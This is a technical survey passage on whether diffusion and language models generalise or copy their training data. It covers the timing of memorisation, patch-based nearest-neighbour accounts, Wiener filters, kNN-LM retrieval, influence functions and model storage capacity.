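D(y, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

This is a weighted comparison with all stored examples, using a Gaussian kernel whose width is the noise level as the similarity function. As the noise shrinks, the weight shifts entirely to the closest image. For example, if the training set is two one-pixel images with values 0 and 1, and the input is 0.4, the output at noise level 1 is about 0.475, which is roughly the average of the two images. At noise level 0.1 it is about 0.00005, which is almost exactly the nearest neighbour.

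Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* why generation then ends in a copy of a training image. As the half-finished image gets closer to a training image, that training image gets more weight, which moves the half-finished image even closer to it.

The copied image is not always the one closest to the starting point. With training images 0, 0.9 and 1, a run that is at 0.4 when the noise level is 1 ends at 0.9 if no further noise is added, although 0 is closer to 0.4. The weighted average of the training images at that noise level is 0.62, so the first steps increase the value, and by the time one image has most of the weight, 0.9 is the closest.

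### New images first, copies later

A diffusion model that reached the perfect solution would be useless as a generator because it would only reproduce its training images, but trained models usually produce new ones. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the closest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second closest.

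The networks, with about four million parameters, reached their best image quality after roughly 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 portraits and 4.9 million for 16,384. At that rate, a network trained on fewer than about 330 portraits would start copying before its images were at their best. With larger training sets, image quality peaks before copying begins. This is the reverse of delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training examples first and generalises later.

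Copying begins later with more data even when each image comes up just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, so all the networks trained on each of their images equally often. Copying still began at a time proportional to the number of images.

Their explanation is that the perfect solution is smooth at high noise levels and very steep at low ones. For the two images 0 and 1, the slope of D halfway between them is 1/(4σ²), which is 0.25 at noise level 1 and 25 at noise level 0.1. Networks tend to learn smooth functions much faster than steep ones. The smooth part is nearly the same for any large sample of portraits, while the steep part depends on which portraits are in the training set.

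In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) derive how the delay before a kernel machine copies its training images grows with the number of images, n. To copy, the model has to learn a separate narrow pull towards each training image. Each pull concerns only 1/n of the training data, so the time needed to learn it grows at least in proportion to n. The derivation assumes a fixed kernel, but they found the same law in small networks that learned features.

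Much larger networks, with about half a billion parameters, also began copying later when they had more training images. They were trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. By the end, 1% of the images generated by the network with the largest training set were copies, compared with 100% for the smaller sets. A network trained on 16,384 images and stopped when copying was about to begin produced good images and no copies. In a text model that learns to fill in masked characters, the training time before copying began was also proportional to the size of the training set.

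Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that these results largely settle why large diffusion models don't copy, because with enough images, copying starts only beyond any reasonable training budget. In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, bigger networks started copying sooner but also produced better images before that point, so a simple ratio of network size to data does not explain both effects. They also found that two common measures of image quality gave nearly the same scores against test images as against training images, even after the network had begun to copy, so a good score on such a measure is no evidence that the generated images are new.

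The proportional delay makes widespread copying unlikely in large models, but it does not rule out copies of particular images. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that obtained almost exact copies of training images from Imagen, a large model whose developers had reported no overfitting. Duplicates in the training set are a known cause of such copies, but not the only one.

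### Similar images from different training sets

Early in training, two models with no training images in common can generate almost the same picture, which is the best evidence that their outputs at that stage do not come from the closest training images. Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA portraits and generated portraits from the same noise with both. The portraits were nearly identical until the networks began copying their training images. After that, the two networks' portraits grew less alike, and each network's became more like its own training images.

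The two sets had no portraits in common, so a generator that returned its nearest stored portrait would have produced different faces from each set. Before copying began, the generated faces must therefore have depended mainly on what the sets shared, such as the usual layout and lighting of a portrait. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes this agreement as robust across architectures and training procedures. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) makes the same point in terms of information, where an image from a model that generalises reveals little about which training set the model had.

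By contrast, the classifiers that Attri and Guth trained on the same random labels classified new images differently from one another. Random labels have no common pattern for two networks to learn, unlike two samples of portraits.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that individual training images start to influence the output earlier than the usual measures suggest. They trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA portraits and compared the images the networks generated from the same noise. The images were most alike early in training and began to diverge while the loss on held-out portraits was still falling. By the usual criterion, fewer than one in a thousand generated images was a copy at any point, but some resembled their closest training portraits in particular features.

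They attribute this to the order in which networks learn. Broad features are similar in any sample of faces, but a network has to learn finer details from the particular faces it is trained on. On artificial data with known rules, the networks began to depend on their own training examples when they started to learn the finer features. Stopping training when the validation loss is lowest therefore prevents outright copying, but the generated images are still somewhat biased towards the training images.

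If a classifier's answers change late in training, that is evidence against its following a nearest-neighbour rule with a fixed distance. A diffusion model, however, gets closer to such a rule as training continues.

### Images assembled from the closest patches

Kamb and Ganguli propose that convolutional diffusion models use nearest neighbours by matching an image to their training data patch by patch, rather than by copying whole images. A convolutional network computes each output pixel from a limited surrounding area and applies the same computation everywhere in the picture. Each of these limits prevents it from representing the perfect solution, so Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best solution within them.

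For each pixel, this solution compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch of the same size in the training images. It then averages the central pixels of those patches with the weights

w_p ∝ exp(−‖y_patch − p‖² / 2σ²),

where p is a training patch. The formula is the one for whole images applied separately at every pixel. Distant parts of a picture can therefore follow different training images, and a patch from the corner of one photograph can end up in the middle of a new one. When the process converges, every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to its surroundings.

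Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, a finished image can be any arrangement of black and white pixels in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. A picture with a black left half and a white right half qualifies, because six of the nine pixels in the patch around a black pixel at the border are black. A single white pixel on a black background is ruled out because the other eight pixels in its patch are black. The number of possible new images grows exponentially with the size of the picture, even though every patch comes from one of the two training images.

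They then ran this formula and the trained networks from the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They adjusted only the patch size, which has to shrink as the noise does. They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one image's pixels that the other accounts for. Across two convolutional architectures and four datasets, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, well above the median for the whole-image solution.

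Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the formula reproduced even this mistake. By the last stages, patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture cannot affect whether a leg forms in a given place.

This supports a nearest-neighbour account, even one using a fixed pixel distance, which fails badly for classifying whole photographs. But it also counts against the idea that a generated image comes from its closest training image, since the patches come from many training images. The account also fits less well when a network includes attention, which connects distant parts of the picture. For a CIFAR-10 model with attention layers, the median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the whole-image solution. The model's pictures often looked like the patchwork with a coherent object carved out of it. Kamb and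 Ganguli do not explain attention's role.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives the same kind of patch matching for models whose pixels take a limited set of values instead of continuous ones. The weights depend on the number of positions at which two patches differ.

### Architecture or data

The rival explanation is that the reliance on nearby pixels comes from the images, not the network. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lukoianov and colleagues on the Wiener filter, the best linear method for removing noise. This filter uses nearby pixels on natural photographs and distant ones on aligned faces, as trained networks do. Imperceptible changes to the training images also altered which pixels a network relied on. According to the survey, the Wiener filter predicts the outputs of trained networks better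 than several recent formulas based on the perfect solution, and combining Kamb and Ganguli's formula with locality derived from the data gives the most accurate prediction so far.

This matters for the nearest-neighbour question because the Wiener filter does not compare its input with individual images at all. It needs only the average training image and the variances and correlations of the pixels. For a single pixel with mean μ and variance v, it returns

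μ + (v / (v + σ²)) · (y − μ).

The training images 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. For the input 0.4, the Wiener filter returns 0.48 at noise level 1, almost the same as the perfect solution's 0.475. At noise level 0.1, the filter returns 0.404, while the perfect solution returns 0.00005. The two methods differ noticeably only when the noise is low enough for individual images to matter. If a network follows the Wiener filter at low noise, it is using statistics of the whole training set. The best prediction combines both methods, which suggests that networks do some of each.

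In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) doubt that either explanation is enough. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA portraits and generated images from the same starting noise.

| Variant of the U-Net | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Four pooling layers | mostly copies of training portraits |
| Three pooling layers (standard) | new and fairly realistic |
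| Two pooling layers | badly distorted |
| Fewer channels | blurred |
| Picture edges joined to the opposite side | no longer arranged by position |

Pooling layers shrink the picture inside the network, so adding more of them lets each output pixel depend on a larger area. Since all the networks were trained on the same data, statistics of the data cannot explain why one copied and another did not. The size of the area cannot fully explain it either, because it is the same in the last two variants as in the standard one. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model produces good new images only if its architecture suits the kind of image. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of architecture from that of training speed, so a variant with more pooling layers may only reach the copying stage earlier, as Bonnaire and colleagues found for wider networks.

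### Which images a model copies first

In classifiers, the memorised photographs are mostly unusual ones. Two papers from 2026 give opposite answers for diffusion models.

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, predict that isolated training images are copied most. Their theory treats the model as a sum of small bumps, one around each training image. The model can generate images between training images whose bumps overlap, but near an isolated image it can only reproduce that image. In the limit of many dimensions, copying begins where the expected number of training images within a certain radius falls below one.

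One test on CIFAR-10 measured each training image's average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. Images generated near a training image were copies more often when this distance was larger. Cars and trucks were copied more than aeroplanes and ships, whose blue backgrounds make their pixels more similar. On CelebA, portraits with hats were copied more than those without.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that diffusion models start reproducing typical training examples earlier in training than unusual ones. They trained models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings built by nested rules, some of which they used more often than others. They recorded when each training string first appeared among the generated ones, and strings made from common parts appeared earlier. They then trained a model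 on 10,000 CelebA portraits and estimated how typical each portrait was from 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick. This model also copied typical portraits earlier.

Before the models reproduced whole training examples, they repeated common parts of them too often. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this is one source of the bland output people call "slop".

The two results may be compatible, because they measure different things. A portrait can have very common attributes and still be far from every other portrait in pixel space, for instance because of its background. When the first copy appears is also a separate measure from the share of outputs that are copies. A model generates typical images more often, so it has more chances to reproduce a typical training image exactly, even if copies make up a larger share of its output near isolated training images.

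Merger and Goldt's criterion is also somewhat biased towards isolated images. Under the usual threshold of one third, a generated image at distance 1 from its closest training image counts as a copy only if the second closest is more than 3 away, which is more likely in a sparse region. Their control, held-out photographs, showed almost no such trend, but held-out photographs are rarely near-copies. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues applied a criterion of the same kind to CelebA and still found typical portraits first, so the criterion cannot explain the whole disagreement.

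### Why language models have no plateau to study

Most language models generate text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train them in roughly a single pass over a vast collection of text. Because the text at each step is new to the model, the training loss measures performance on new text and stays close to the validation loss. Researchers therefore have no long period after the model has fitted its training set in which to watch its other predictions change. Natural text also often allows several continuations, so even an excellent model cannot predict every next token correctly unless it has stored the passage.

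Fine-tuning is different because it often repeats a small training set. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice science questions for three passes. The training loss fell abruptly from 0.8 to 0.5 when the second pass began, and to below 0.2 when the third began. It hardly changed within those passes. They concluded that the model had learned to recognise many questions after training on them once.

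A second experiment, in which the step size varied during each pass and the questions stayed in the same order, supports this. In the second pass, the loss was low on questions the model had seen during large steps in the first pass, and rose again on those it had seen during small steps. These experiments were informal and used already trained models, but they suggest that a model can memorise even when there is no plateau. In another run, validation loss rose during the third pass while the model's ranking of the possible answers kept improving, so memorising the questions did not stop it from getting better at new ones.

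### Adding a nearest-neighbour store

If a language model already predicted by looking up similar passages, an explicit look-up of the same passages should add little. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, tested such a combination, which they call kNN-LM. They ran a trained language model over its own training text and stored its representation of every context together with the token that followed. For a new context, kNN-LM finds the closest stored representations and turns the tokens that followed them into probabilities, with closer ones counting more. It then mixes these with the network's own probabilities:

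p(token) = λ p_neighbours(token) + (1 − λ) p_network(token).

If the network gives the right name a probability of 0.2, the neighbours give it 0.8 and λ is 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.35.

On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the store lowered perplexity by 2.9 points to 15.79, with no further training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that always chose evenly among 16 tokens would have a perplexity of 16. The store helped most with rare patterns such as facts. A nearest-neighbour search on the network's own representations therefore found useful information in its training text that the network alone had not extracted.

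Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a network without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units to limit overfitting, until it had memorised the training text. Mixing this network's predictions with the original network's improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. So a network can memorise its training text without using it the way a nearest-neighbour search would.

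Later work makes the benefit of retrieval look smaller. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the improvement without stored examples, by combining predictions from two different representations inside the network. An approximate search, which sometimes misses the closest example, also worked better than an exact one. If the gain came mainly from copying the closest contexts, one would expect exact search to work better.

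*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) tested kNN-LM on 22 datasets with base models of seven to eight billion parameters. Retrieving from stored text improved perplexity and sometimes helped on tasks that depend on remembered facts, but the model struggled with tasks that require reasoning. Even its correct answers on reasoning tasks often came from accidental associations. The stores held at most 610 million tokens, so larger ones might do better. The results are consistent with the idea that similar passages help much more with facts than with procedures.

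### Which training texts an answer depends on

A more direct question is which training texts have the most influence on a model's answer. Retraining a large model without each text is impractical, so researchers estimate influence from gradients. If f is the model's output, ℓᵢ the loss on training text i, n the number of texts and H the curvature of the average loss, leaving out text i changes the output by approximately

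(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

This resembles the tangent kernel, which also takes the dot product of the gradients for two inputs, but H⁻¹ accounts for how tightly the rest of the data constrains each combination of parameters.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied an approximation of this formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence was uneven but spread over many training texts, so typical answers did not seem to come from just a few. In small models, the most influential texts often shared exact phrases with the question, while in larger models they more often shared a theme with it, sometimes across languages. But a text's influence dropped sharply if its key phrases came in the opposite order, so generalisation in these models had clear limits.

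In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which pretraining texts most influenced models of 7 and 35 billion parameters when they answered factual and simple mathematical questions. For factual questions, the influential texts differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. Those for mathematical questions rarely contained the answer but often showed the method in a formula or in code. Texts that influenced one calculation also tended to influence others of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line.

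A language model somewhat resembles a look-up of particular texts when it states facts, but for calculations the evidence favours a procedure learned from many texts with different numbers. Those texts could still count as "close" under a learned distance if it ignored the numbers and compared the methods.

These conclusions depend on the estimates, which can be poor. Take the model y = wx with the training points (1, 1) and (2, 3). The best fit is w = 1.4, so the prediction at x = 10 is 14. Without the second point, w is 1 and the prediction is 10, a change of −4. The formula gives −0.8 because it uses the curvature of the loss with both points included, and most of that curvature comes from the point being removed. A single text in a huge collection usually contributes a much smaller share of the curvature, but a text that is the only source of some fact may not, and the formula can then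 seriously underestimate its influence.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates are often poor predictions of what happens when a deep network is retrained. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* that the estimates better approximate a different quantity, roughly the effect of adjusting the existing network while keeping it near its current state. Grosse and colleagues accept this interpretation. Their rankings may therefore identify texts that support an answer in the present model without predicting what a model trained from scratch would output.

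Ruis and colleagues also ranked only five million documents, a small part of the training data, so the most influential text for a question may not have been among them. Broad patterns, such as the difference between facts and calculations, are more trustworthy than the claim that a particular text produced a particular answer.

### How much text a model can store

Storage limits give a rough check on the idea that a language model keeps its training set. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated what a model retains about a particular text from what it could predict from general knowledge of language. They trained models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn, and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text, models retained less about each passage once the training set exceeded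 this capacity.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to keep the text as 1-NN would. The model could still store a small selection of it word for word. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues report that several studies, including that of Morris and colleagues, found that rare or atypical texts are overrepresented among those that language models memorise. They themselves found the opposite for diffusion models, and they leave open whether models that predict the next token also begin by copying typical examples.
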